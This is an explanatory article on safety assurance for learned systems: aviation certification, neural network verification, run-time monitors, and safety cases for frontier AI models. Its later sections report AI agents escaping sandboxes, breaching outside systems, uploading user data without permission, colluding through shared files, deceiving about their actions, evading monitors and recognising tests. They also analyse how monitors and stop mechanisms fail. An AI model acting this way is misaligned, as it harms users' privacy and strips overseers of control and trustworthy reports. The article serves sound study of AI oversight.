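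Bloomfield and Rushby start from the same opacity but conclude that the learned component should be treated as untrusted, with something outside it checking its behavior while it runs. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024), they had already looked for lessons in critical systems such as aircraft flight control. A conventional program can do the checking when a safe limit is easy to state, such as a minimum altitude. Checking whether a camera has missed an obstacle may require a second learned component. Knight and Leveson's experiment suggests that two networks that find the same images difficult could fail together, even if separate teams trained them.

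## Certifying learned components for aircraft

A company that wants to put software in a civil aircraft normally shows that it followed DO-178C, a 2011 standard that American and European regulators accept. The standard assumes that people wrote the program and can read it. Regulators and standards bodies are now working out what should replace the requirements that a neural network cannot meet.

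### What the strictest level requires

DO-178C grades software from Level A to Level E by the worst effect a failure could have. Level A covers software whose failure could destroy the aircraft. Level A has 71 objectives, and for 30 of them someone other than the author must check the work.

Developers must show *traceability* in both directions, meaning that every requirement leads to code and every piece of code leads back to a requirement. At Level A they must also account for machine instructions added by the compiler that match nothing in the source code.

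They must also measure *structural coverage*, which is how much of the program the tests have exercised. Suppose a program acts only if

```
A AND (B OR C)
```

IBM's unit tests on the Shuttle took each decision both ways, which needs only two tests for a decision with three conditions, A, B and C. For Level A software, DO-178C requires testers to show that each condition can change the outcome on its own, which takes at least four tests. If the tests leave some code unexercised, either they are incomplete or the code does something that no requirement called for.

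### Why full coverage says little about a network

The code that runs a simple neural network is short:

```
FOR each neuron
    total = bias + sum of (weight × input)
    IF total < 0 THEN total = 0
```

The network's code contains one decision, which depends on whether a neuron's total is negative or positive. In a network with 300 neurons, a single input will usually make some totals negative and others positive, so one test can achieve full coverage. The same test would probably still achieve it if somebody replaced every weight with a random number, although the network would then be useless.

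The network's behavior depends on which neurons output zero for a given input. With 300 neurons, there are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros. Many of these can never occur, but the rest are still too many to test.

| DO-178C activity | What it shows for ordinary code | What it shows for a network |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing code to requirements | Why each line exists | Why the code that runs the network exists, but not why any weight has its value |
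| Reviewing the code | Whether the logic is right | Whether the arithmetic is right |
| Measuring coverage | Untested or unwanted code | Almost nothing about learned behavior |
| Independent checking | Mistakes the author missed | The same, if the checkers also have independent data |

In 2021, a joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, two bodies that write aviation standards, published a study of these gaps. *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* explains why existing standards "cannot be reliably used" for machine learning.

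### What regulators propose instead

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls its main replacement *learning assurance*. In a passage quoted by Aviation Today (2021), the agency proposed moving the effort toward the data, the training and its verification. It said the hardest part is guaranteeing that a network trained on samples will perform well enough on data outside those samples.

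An applicant first defines the *operating domain*, the conditions in which the network may be used. For a network that finds runways in camera images, this might be daylight approaches to paved runways with at least five kilometers of visibility. The data must then represent that domain. If engineers describe an approach by ten conditions, each with five possible values, there are 5¹⁰ combinations, or about 9.8 million. They can't photograph them all, so they must argue that their sample is good enough. The aircraft also needs a way to detect that it has left the domain.

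EASA's W-shaped development process adds a second V, for data and training, to the classical V-model. Engineers verify the network after training and again after converting it to run on the aircraft's hardware. The second check is necessary because the conversion can change the arithmetic.

EASA (2026) described its framework in a September paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific. It distinguishes four levels of AI:

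- Level 0 gathers and analyzes information without any link to decisions.
- Level 1 assists a person.
- Level 2 makes decisions or acts under human oversight.
- Level 3 operates with little or no human intervention in real time.

These levels describe how people and machines share the work, while DO-178C's levels describe how much harm a failure could cause. A Level 1 assistant could still be dangerous if it gave a pilot the wrong position for the runway. EASA therefore wants the assurance effort to depend on both the safety risk and how much people rely on the system. Designers can also make the network less critical by ensuring that its failure alone cannot cause an accident.

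Most of this framework was still a proposal in late 2026.

| Document | Status |
|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 2 | Published in March 2024 for Levels 1 and 2 |
| EASA concept paper, proposed Issue 3 | Released in June 2026, with comments due by August 12 |
| EASA rule proposal NPA 2025-07 | Published in November 2025 |
| FAA roadmap for AI safety assurance | Published in 2024 |
| SAE and EUROCAE standard, ARP6983/ED-324 | Draft opened for comment in August 2025, with publication then planned for June 2026 |

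EASA (2026) announced that the proposed Issue 3 adds Level 3 systems and *reinforcement learning*, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. The rule proposal responds to the European Union's AI Act and contains general specifications. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply them to particular areas of aviation.

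The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has taken a more gradual approach. The FAA's roadmap separates "learned" systems, which stay fixed after training, from "learning" systems, which keep changing in use, according to Airways Magazine. Unmanned Airspace reported that the FAA also planned to take a direct part in applicants' projects and to ask applicants to disclose any use of AI early.

The joint standard from SAE International and EUROCAE is the closest counterpart to DO-178C. The committee's slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), describe it as guidelines for developing and assuring aircraft systems that use machine learning. EUROCAE gives June 2027 as the target date for a separate document on reinforcement learning. Despite this work, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year project,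 found uncertainty about how to certify machine-learning systems with confidence.

### Proving properties of ACAS Xu

Formal proof can provide some of the evidence that coverage no longer does. Researchers have tried it most often on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers precomputed the best advice for a huge number of possible encounters and stored it in a table of more than 2 gigabytes. The wider ACAS X family cannot run on current aircraft computers, according to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), so researchers have used neural networks to compress the data.

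For ACAS Xu, they trained 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous pieces of advice and nine values for the time until the aircraft reach the same altitude. Each network receives five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its relative heading and the two speeds. It calculates five scores, for "clear of conflict" and for weak or strong turns to the left or right, and the lowest score determines the advice. Each network has 300 neurons in six layers and about 13,000 weights and other parameters. At 4 bytes per parameter, all 45 fit in

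45 × 13,000 × 4 ≈ 2.3 megabytes

which is roughly a thousandth of the table's size.

Engineers stated ten properties that the networks should have. One is that "clear of conflict" must never have the lowest score when another aircraft is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and approaching fast.

To prove a property, a solver searches for an input that breaks it and shows that none exists. A network with two neurons is enough to show how this works. Let the input *x* lie between −1 and 1, and let

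*a* = max(0, *x*), *b* = max(0, −*x*), output = *a* + *b*

The solver must prove that the output never exceeds 1. Each neuron can reach 1, so adding their separate limits gives an upper bound of 2, which is too high to prove the property. The solver can then split the problem by the sign of *x*. If *x* is positive, *b* is 0 and the output is *x*, which is at most 1. If *x* is negative, *a* is 0 and the output is −*x*, which is also at most 1. This proves the property. If the limit had been 0.9, the first case would have produced a counterexample, such as *x* = 0.95.

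Splitting on all 300 neurons would create far too many cases. Reluplex, which Guy Katz and colleagues published in 2017, avoids most splits. It adapts the simplex method, a standard way of solving systems of linear constraints. It first lets neurons violate the max(0, *x*) rule, then repairs the violations one at a time, and splits on a neuron only if the repairs keep failing.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the original ACAS Xu proofs took between seconds and days, and that some never finished. The competition checks four properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 queries. In 2025, three tools settled every query within the limit of 116 seconds per query. They proved the property in 139 queries and found counterexamples in the other 47. Part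 of the improvement must come from faster hardware, since one tool ran on a machine with 64 virtual processors and the other two used graphics processors.

Each counterexample is a specific encounter that engineers can examine to decide whether the network or the property is wrong. But proving all ten properties would still leave most encounters uncovered. The property above, for example, doesn't apply to an aircraft 1,900 feet away. It also concerns one piece of advice at a time, while whether two aircraft collide depends on a sequence of advice, how the aircraft respond and whether the sensors measured the distance correctly.

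The original table makes a more complete check possible. In a method called Safety Nets, engineers run every entry through the network and store the inputs it gets wrong in a small lookup table. If the original table had 100 million entries and the network got 1 percent of them wrong, the lookup table would need a million entries. A less accurate network would need a larger lookup table but could be just as safe. The method works because ACAS X has a complete specification that was produced without the network. It would not work for a network that interprets camera images, because nobody has a table of the right answer for every possible image.

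### Larger networks and local robustness

The most successful tools now work somewhat differently from Reluplex. They calculate upper and lower bounds for whole layers at once on graphics processors, and split the problem only where the bounds are too loose. The table shows how many queries the winning tool of 2025, α,β-CROWN, settled by proof or counterexample.

| Network | Parameters in each network | Queries settled |
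|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Predicting the remaining life of an aircraft part | 60,000 to 262,000 | 62 of 62 |
| Steering an aircraft on a taxiway | 203,000 | 60 of 60 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 125 of 200 |
| Image classifiers for 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 129 of 200 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

The difficulty of verifying a network depends on more than its size. The tool settled every query about VGG-16, some of which changed only one pixel, but failed on over a third of the queries about transformers roughly 2,000 times smaller. Transformers contain more complicated operations, and the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the transformer queries, had left out any that a simple method could easily prove.

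*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition with 13 tools and 3,618 queries about 553 networks. The largest network was still VGG-16. A new format let the organizers state properties that relate two networks, or two runs of the same network, and they used it for further ACAS Xu queries.

Many of the image queries concern *local robustness*, which means that the answer stays the same for every small change to one image. For the vision transformers, each color value could change by at most 1/255. In a benchmark for indoor robots, the camera moved by distances such as a hundredth of a millimeter. A proof covers every change in this range, which testing cannot do, but it does not cover other images, larger changes, or other kinds of change, such as rain on the lens. Robustness proofs also do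 not improve accuracy, and the transformers in the competition classified only about 60 percent of ordinary test images correctly.

In the taxiway example, a second network generates camera images from the aircraft's position and heading and two numbers that represent the surroundings, then feeds those images to the steering network. This lets the solver consider a whole range of positions instead of a single image. However, the proof applies only to images that the second network can generate, so it does not cover puddles if that network never produces them.

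The tools can also be wrong. One 2025 benchmark contained 50 properties that the organizers knew to be false but whose counterexamples were hard to find. NeuralSAT and CORA reported 12 and 18 of them, respectively, as proved. Kaulen and colleagues also found inputs that broke a property on one computer but not on another because of rounding. A proof that assumes exact arithmetic may therefore not hold for the network running on the aircraft's processor.

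Two researchers at Stony Brook University created vibecheck, the tool that came second in the 2026 competition, in two months, mostly with the language model Claude Opus 4.8. An aircraft manufacturer would need evidence that the tool's answers were right, though the way it was created does not make them wrong. EASA holds that a tool must be qualified if people rely on its output for safety without checking it independently. A counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but a proof is much harder to check. The competition's organizers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can verify.

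### Run-time assurance

Engineers can also limit what the network can do without fully understanding it. In *run-time assurance*, a simple, verified monitor checks the network's behavior and switches control to a safe controller when the system is about to break a limit. The best-known version is the Simplex architecture. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the safe controller only has to keep the system safe or return it to safety, so it doesn't have to do everything the network does.

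Suppose a network must not fly an aircraft below a certain altitude. The safe controller recovers by pulling up at 10 meters per second squared, and it takes half a second to respond. The monitor checks the aircraft every 0.1 seconds, and the altitude could be wrong by 10 meters. If the aircraft is descending at *v* meters per second, it needs

0.6*v* + *v*²/20 + 10

meters to recover. The first term covers the delays, the second the pull-up and the third the measurement error. At 50 meters per second this is 30 + 125 + 10 = 165 meters, so the monitor should switch when the aircraft is 165 meters above the limit.

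This rule assumes the rate of descent does not increase during the delay. If the network could accelerate the descent by 10 meters per second squared for those 0.6 seconds, the aircraft would need about 199 meters. A cautious rule must allow for the worst command the network could give, so it will sometimes take control when there is no real danger.

The monitor and the safe controller are ordinary programs, small enough for engineers to inspect and test under DO-178C. On the Shuttle, NASA put most of its trust in the large primary program, and crews stayed with it when in doubt. Run-time assurance reverses this by trusting the simple channel, and the system should switch to it when there is any doubt. The switch is automatic and can be reversed once the aircraft is safe, as in NASA's earlier F-8 experiment. A shared sensor remains a weakness in both designs. If the altimeter reads 300 meters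 too high, the monitor in this example will act too late.

### Tests in flight and in simulation

A sudden switch can be rough, so some monitors adjust commands instead. They use a *control barrier function*, a number that is positive while the aircraft is safe and reaches zero at the limit. In the simplest form, the monitor restricts how fast that number may fall. If the number is the aircraft's height above the limit and may fall by 10 percent per second, the aircraft may descend at 30 meters per second when it is 300 meters above the limit, but at only 10 when it is 100 meters above. Commands that meet this restriction pass through unchanged.

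*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes flight tests of this method on an F-16 fighter. The system enforced limits on acceleration and altitude, kept the aircraft out of forbidden areas, and handled several of these constraints at once. The aircraft stayed within its limits throughout the tests, and the system changed the pilot's commands as little as possible.

The tests show that such a monitor can work on a fast, real aircraft, though it was supervising a human pilot. The same method can supervise a network, since it uses only the commands and the aircraft's state, but a faulty network might issue sequences of commands that no pilot would try.

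Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Case Study*, supervised a network, but only in a simulation of a small wheeled robot. Their program calculated all the positions the robot could soon reach. If these included an obstacle, an obstacle-avoidance controller took over from the network. The researchers found the strategy effective, but a robot on the ground can easily make itself safe by stopping.

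### What a monitor must be able to check

An aircraft cannot stop in the air, so its safe controller needs a safe path to fly. Climbing away is usually safe during an approach, but may not be if the aircraft is short of fuel or has lost an engine. Engineers have to show that such a path exists at every point where the monitor might switch to that controller.

The monitor also needs a definition of danger that it can check. Altitude limits and forbidden areas are easy to define. In flight testing, however, pilots deliberately fly hard maneuvers in aircraft whose behavior is only partly known, so nobody can define exactly where danger begins. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) proposes learning from simulated flights when to warn the pilot. Engineers could, for example, take 1,000 simulated flights that ended badly and set the alarm so that it would have sounded in 950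 of them. The guarantee is statistical, and it holds only if real flights resemble the simulated ones.

Perception errors are even harder to catch. If a network places the runway 40 meters to the left of its true position, the aircraft may be at a normal altitude and speed all the way to the ground. A monitor could compare the network's estimate with satellite navigation, but if satellite navigation were accurate and reliable enough to settle every disagreement, the aircraft would hardly need the network. A check accurate to within 30 meters can still catch the 40-meter error in most cases, while the network supplies the precision for landing. Avoiding errors too small for the check to detect depends on the quality of the network, and the evidence for that quality is its data, its tests and whatever engineers have been able to prove about it.

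## Assurance for large general-purpose models

A monitor can protect an aircraft because engineers can state a minimum altitude, but no one has an equivalent limit for a large language model that answers questions, writes programs and works as an *agent*, using tools such as a command line to carry out multi-step tasks. In July 2026, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was testing its agents' hacking skills when the agents got past the barriers that kept them off the internet. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and reached some private data. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report* reports that OpenAI considers this the most severe incident of its kind so far.

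### Why these models are the hardest case

Large general-purpose models take on open-ended tasks, so tests can't cover them all. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained to work for long periods. OpenAI paused access after the model failed in ways that pre-deployment tests had not covered. It then replayed a small set of the earlier situations with new safeguards, which caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. Like IBM's checklists, a replay guards against kinds of failure that have already appeared, but it provides little evidence about new kinds.

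Nobody can write a complete requirement for a general-purpose model. In two cases that OpenAI later disclosed, models uploaded data and an image to public file-hosting sites without asking the user, to get citations or search results. Users often want a model to upload files, but these uploads violated expectations about privacy that a user would seldom think to write down.

A model's operating domain changes with its access. OpenAI trains its most capable models without live internet access. But employees using a model for work can give it access to the wider internet, their Slack messages and the company's code, as IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* explains. Good behavior in training is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave with that wider access.

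Developers also replace models quickly. OpenAI canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra less than a month after introducing GPT-6 Astra, while a Shuttle software update could take 28 months. In 2025, City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* cited a Financial Times report that some testers had days to test a new model, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. OpenAI has since tightened its rules.

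Finally, a model may recognize a test and behave differently during it. If so, a million tests without a failure would reveal little about how the model behaves in ordinary use. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has worked through hypothetical cases in which a model might deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities. OpenAI now advises developers to track how often models recognize tests and to set thresholds that block further work. OpenAI therefore takes the problem seriously, but its advice does not show how common the problem is.

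### A safety case with a weak link

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use and setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) gives a similar definition and traces the practice to older safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes safety cases as one way for developers of the most capable models to explain why they think their systems are safe enough.

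A developer might claim that a model will not reach any outside computer for more than a minute during a training run, and argue for this in three steps. The last column shows what happened to each step on September 20, 2026, when a model in training at OpenAI found a gap in the network settings.

| Step in the argument | Possible evidence | September 20 |
|---|---|---|
| The model has no route to the internet | Other models have tried to break out and failed | The model reached an outside chatbot |
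| If it finds a route, monitoring will detect it | The monitor catches replayed incidents | The monitor raised an alert, and a person acknowledged it |
| After an alert, the job will stop at once | Engineers have timed the stop system | The automatic stop failed |

Staff shut the run down by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. The third step was the weakest, because nothing else in the argument limited how long the model stayed connected.

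OpenAI has since built a system called Control Room, which prevents further output from a model within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop, but someone or something must first give that instruction. In August, OpenAI's targets were to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern, and to pause the activity if staff could not rule out a serious violation within another 30 minutes. If those targets still apply and both steps take the full time allowed, the model could keep working for an hour before the 35 seconds begin, which would make the decision to stop the weakest part of the process. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* adds that OpenAI has published no independent test results or figures on false alarms.

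If Control Room itself breaks down, it refuses all requests. An automatic shutdown was too dangerous for the Shuttle in flight, but a training job can be stopped safely.

The steps may also fail together. Suppose a model escapes in 1 run out of 100 and the monitor fails in 1 run out of 100. If the two failures are independent, an unnoticed escape happens once in 10,000 runs. If the skills needed to escape also let the model evade the monitor half the time, an unnoticed escape happens once in 200 runs.

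### What developers have committed to

On September 29, 2026, OpenAI set out guidelines in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. They cover only the reinforcement learning part of training. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* quotes the company calling safety cases an "aspirational north star". OpenAI conceded that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

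The guidelines apply several controls to the training process:

- People and AI agents review the training data for tasks that a model could cheat on.
- Automated graders do not see the model's written reasoning, so that training does not teach it to hide its intentions.
- Records of what agents did go into storage that nobody can alter afterwards.
- A monitor can alert a person on call and pause the run automatically.

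The blogger thezvi writes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist approve a run.

By November, OpenAI was using safety cases routinely. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, reports that every research job in which a model acts as an agent must be linked to an approved safety case. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. A computer can easily enforce the link to a safety case by refusing any job that lacks one, but the link does not ensure that the safety case's argument is sound.

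These controls require extra computing, which Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) puts at about 20 percent of the model use that OpenAI monitors. The company also reported significant delays to its research.

### Objections to safety cases

One objection is that a safety case can become paperwork. In 2006, a British Nimrod aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. In *Building safety and risk*, Harbottle, a former army pilot, recalls that safety in military aviation had been largely a paper exercise and that it was unclear who was accountable. She still defends the method. In her view, the people who write a good safety case must convince themselves as well as the regulator, and must keep revising it as the system changes.

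Nancy Leveson, who chaired the 1993 review of the Shuttle software, warned in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. She wanted analysts to try to show that it is unsafe. OpenAI partly does this in its guidelines, which provide for written dissents in which people explain before a run how it might go wrong.

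That remedy works only if employees feel free to object, just as IBM's error records depended on programmers reporting their own mistakes without fear of punishment. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two says his former colleagues are now afraid to speak.

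thezvi worries about safety cases that list risks one by one, presumably because a list omits whatever nobody thought of. He doubts that following all the guidelines would amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, but thinks it would be far better than current practice. He also wants OpenAI to record an incident whenever a model attempts something forbidden, even if a safeguard prevents it. The Shuttle's engineers did something similar when they reported errors that had never caused a failure.

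### OpenAI's practice compared with the Shuttle's

| Practice | Shuttle software | OpenAI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Anyone in NASA or its contractors could report an error | Any employee can report an incident |
| Deadline | None for public disclosure | Public disclosure in 6 or 12 business days, longer for complex cases |
| Cause | IBM looked for the root cause and for the checks that had missed it | The guidelines call for a root cause and a review afterwards |
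| Similar errors | Programmers searched the code | Staff review what models did in the past |
| Authority over a release | NASA's control boards, and a manager who could refuse to sign | OpenAI's leadership, with a board committee above it |

OpenAI's public explanations are much less specific than IBM's. The company told Axios that six incidents it had disclosed resulted from inadequate security controls and from models improving faster than expected. A Shuttle engineer would have wanted to know which control failed and why earlier checks had not exposed it.

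OpenAI's search for similar failures is more impressive. The company has reviewed its models' past activity and told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized actions. In one of the six incidents, models in separate training runs used an internal file store to exchange answers, which closely resembles how agents in the Hugging Face breach set up unauthorized ways to communicate.

OpenAI had spent two weeks in August strengthening its barriers and attacking them to find weaknesses, but this did not prevent the September escape. OpenAI then halted training of its most capable models for 11 days. Its own agents found more previously unknown flaws during that time, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

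#### Who can stop a release

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal safety group makes recommendations, and the company's leadership accepts or rejects them. A board committee oversees these decisions and can delay a release, Tweakers reported in *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren*.

The company used its power to stop the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done. It also carried on with tasks without asking permission. The decision was real but commercially easy. Sam Altman, the chief executive, called it part of the normal course of business, since users would not have liked the model. A harder test would come if the safety staff wanted to hold back a popular and profitable model.

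IBM wrote the Shuttle's software, and NASA decided whether to fly it. NASA had its own schedule to protect, but the developer did not make the decision. OpenAI builds its model, judges the evidence and earns money from the release.

#### How independent the evaluators are

From July 21 to August 11, 2026, two nonprofit groups, METR and Redwood Research, each placed a researcher inside OpenAI to examine its AI monitoring system. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found several new weaknesses, including one that would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitor. OpenAI said it had corrected the weaknesses that affected safeguards in use, but the evaluators had not checked the corrections.

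METR also spent about 11 weeks examining how quickly Anthropic's models were improving. The table applies the 1993 committee's technical, managerial and financial tests to both projects and to OpenAI's own safety staff.

| Evaluators | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safety staff | Partial: separate work, same company | Little: leadership has the final decision | None |
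| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | Good, though on OpenAI's devices | Partial: OpenAI controlled access and could redact the public summary | Partial for METR: no fees, but free use of models |
| METR at Anthropic | Good: its own conclusions, from Anthropic's data | Partial: Anthropic redacted the report | Partial, for the same reason |

METR is more financially independent than Intermetrics, the outside reviewer that the Shuttle program paid. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations. But it depends on developers for access, and they can stop inviting it to evaluate their models.

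Redaction is the more serious limit. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic's redactions removed some findings behind METR's conclusions about risk. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he replies that publishing the causes of the speedup would show competitors how to go faster. That is a good reason for secrecy, but it means outsiders must trust METR instead of inspecting the evidence. METR's earlier assessment of four developers, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), had less of this problem. It said that, apart from stated exceptions, the developers had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

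OpenAI has since signed agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect this. Goodfire will analyze models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so its role is closer to that of a specialist on the development team than that of an independent judge.

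### What is voluntary and what is law

OpenAI's training guidelines and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence are both voluntary. Under the accord, OpenAI and other companies agreed in September 2026 to outside assessments of their safety controls.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company meets California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. It covers models that OpenAI has released and, in some cases, internal use where a model might get around human oversight. Most of what OpenAI promises about training therefore falls outside this framework.

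Governments can still stop a release in other ways. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred foreign users from two of Anthropic's models, and the company withdrew them until the government lifted the restrictions. The restrictions were binding under export law, as Hindustan Times' *Trump administration approves OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rollout after safety testing* explains.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went through a nominally voluntary review. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval* reports that Altman told staff the government would approve the first customers one by one. In practice this gave officials a veto, but without published criteria like those a regulator gives aircraft makers. California has also sued OpenAI, alleging 80 incidents of "loss of control", so a court may decide what care the law already requires.

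### Code and proofs that people can check

A developer can have a model write an ordinary program for a job instead of trusting the model to do the job itself. People can read that program, trace it to requirements and test it as IBM did for the Shuttle, so it doesn't matter that nobody understands the model that wrote it.

The difficulty is that code now arrives faster than people can review it, as He and colleagues pointed out in July 2026. The Shuttle's updates changed only about 210 lines a year for each IBM verifier, and a language model can write that many in minutes. Other models can help review code, and OpenAI's agents found a serious flaw in Brotli, a widely used data-compression program. But a model that reviews code may share blind spots with the model that wrote it, just as Knight and Leveson's programmers shared blind spots with one another.

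A *machine-checked proof* avoids this problem. The model writes a program and a proof that the program meets a precise specification. A small, conventional program called a proof checker then checks every step of the proof. This check is mechanical even when the proof is very hard to find, so nobody has to trust the model.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) builds a larger proposal on this idea. It calls for a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in the modelled world.

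Suppose a language model writes a controller for a 1,000-liter water tank. The specification says that the tank must never overflow. The world model says that water enters at no more than 2 liters a second, that the valve closes within 3 seconds of a command, and that the sensor is exact. If the controller orders the valve to close at 994 liters, the level can reach at most

994 + 2 × 3 = 1,000 liters

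This proves the claim for every possible inflow up to the limit. But if the real valve takes 4 seconds, the level can reach 1,002 liters and the tank overflows. The proof is still correct, but only for the faster valve it assumed. The wrong engine delay in the lunar module's documents would have undermined a proof in the same way.

The specification can be wrong too. The Shuttle's actuator display showed an error message when the crew entered an invalid number, but then overwrote unrelated memory. A proof that every invalid entry produces an error message would have succeeded on the faulty code. The proof would have failed, exposing the error, only if the specification had also required that an invalid entry change nothing else.

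People must therefore still review the specification, which may be nearly as much work as reviewing the code. For example, a formal specification would need much of the detail in the 2,500 pages written for the Shuttle's GPS change.

*seL4* (Klein et al., 2009) reports a proof that about 8,700 lines of an operating system's core met their specification. The work took around 20 person-years, including building tools. At that rate, the Shuttle's 420,000 lines would have needed nearly 1,000 person-years. Models that write proofs could greatly reduce this effort, because a proof checker would reject their mistakes.

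The seL4 proof assumed that the compiler and hardware worked correctly, and such assumptions sometimes fail. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) found 16 bugs in three verified systems, mostly where verified code met unverified code. Similarly, a web service with perfectly proved logic might still use Brotli to unpack incoming data, and an attacker could take control through the Brotli flaw.

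This route suits a tank controller, a compiler or the program that blocks a model's access to the internet, but not yet an assistant that handles a person's letters. Engineers could prove that the assistant never sends a letter without permission, but proving that no letter will mislead its reader would require a world model that includes the reader.
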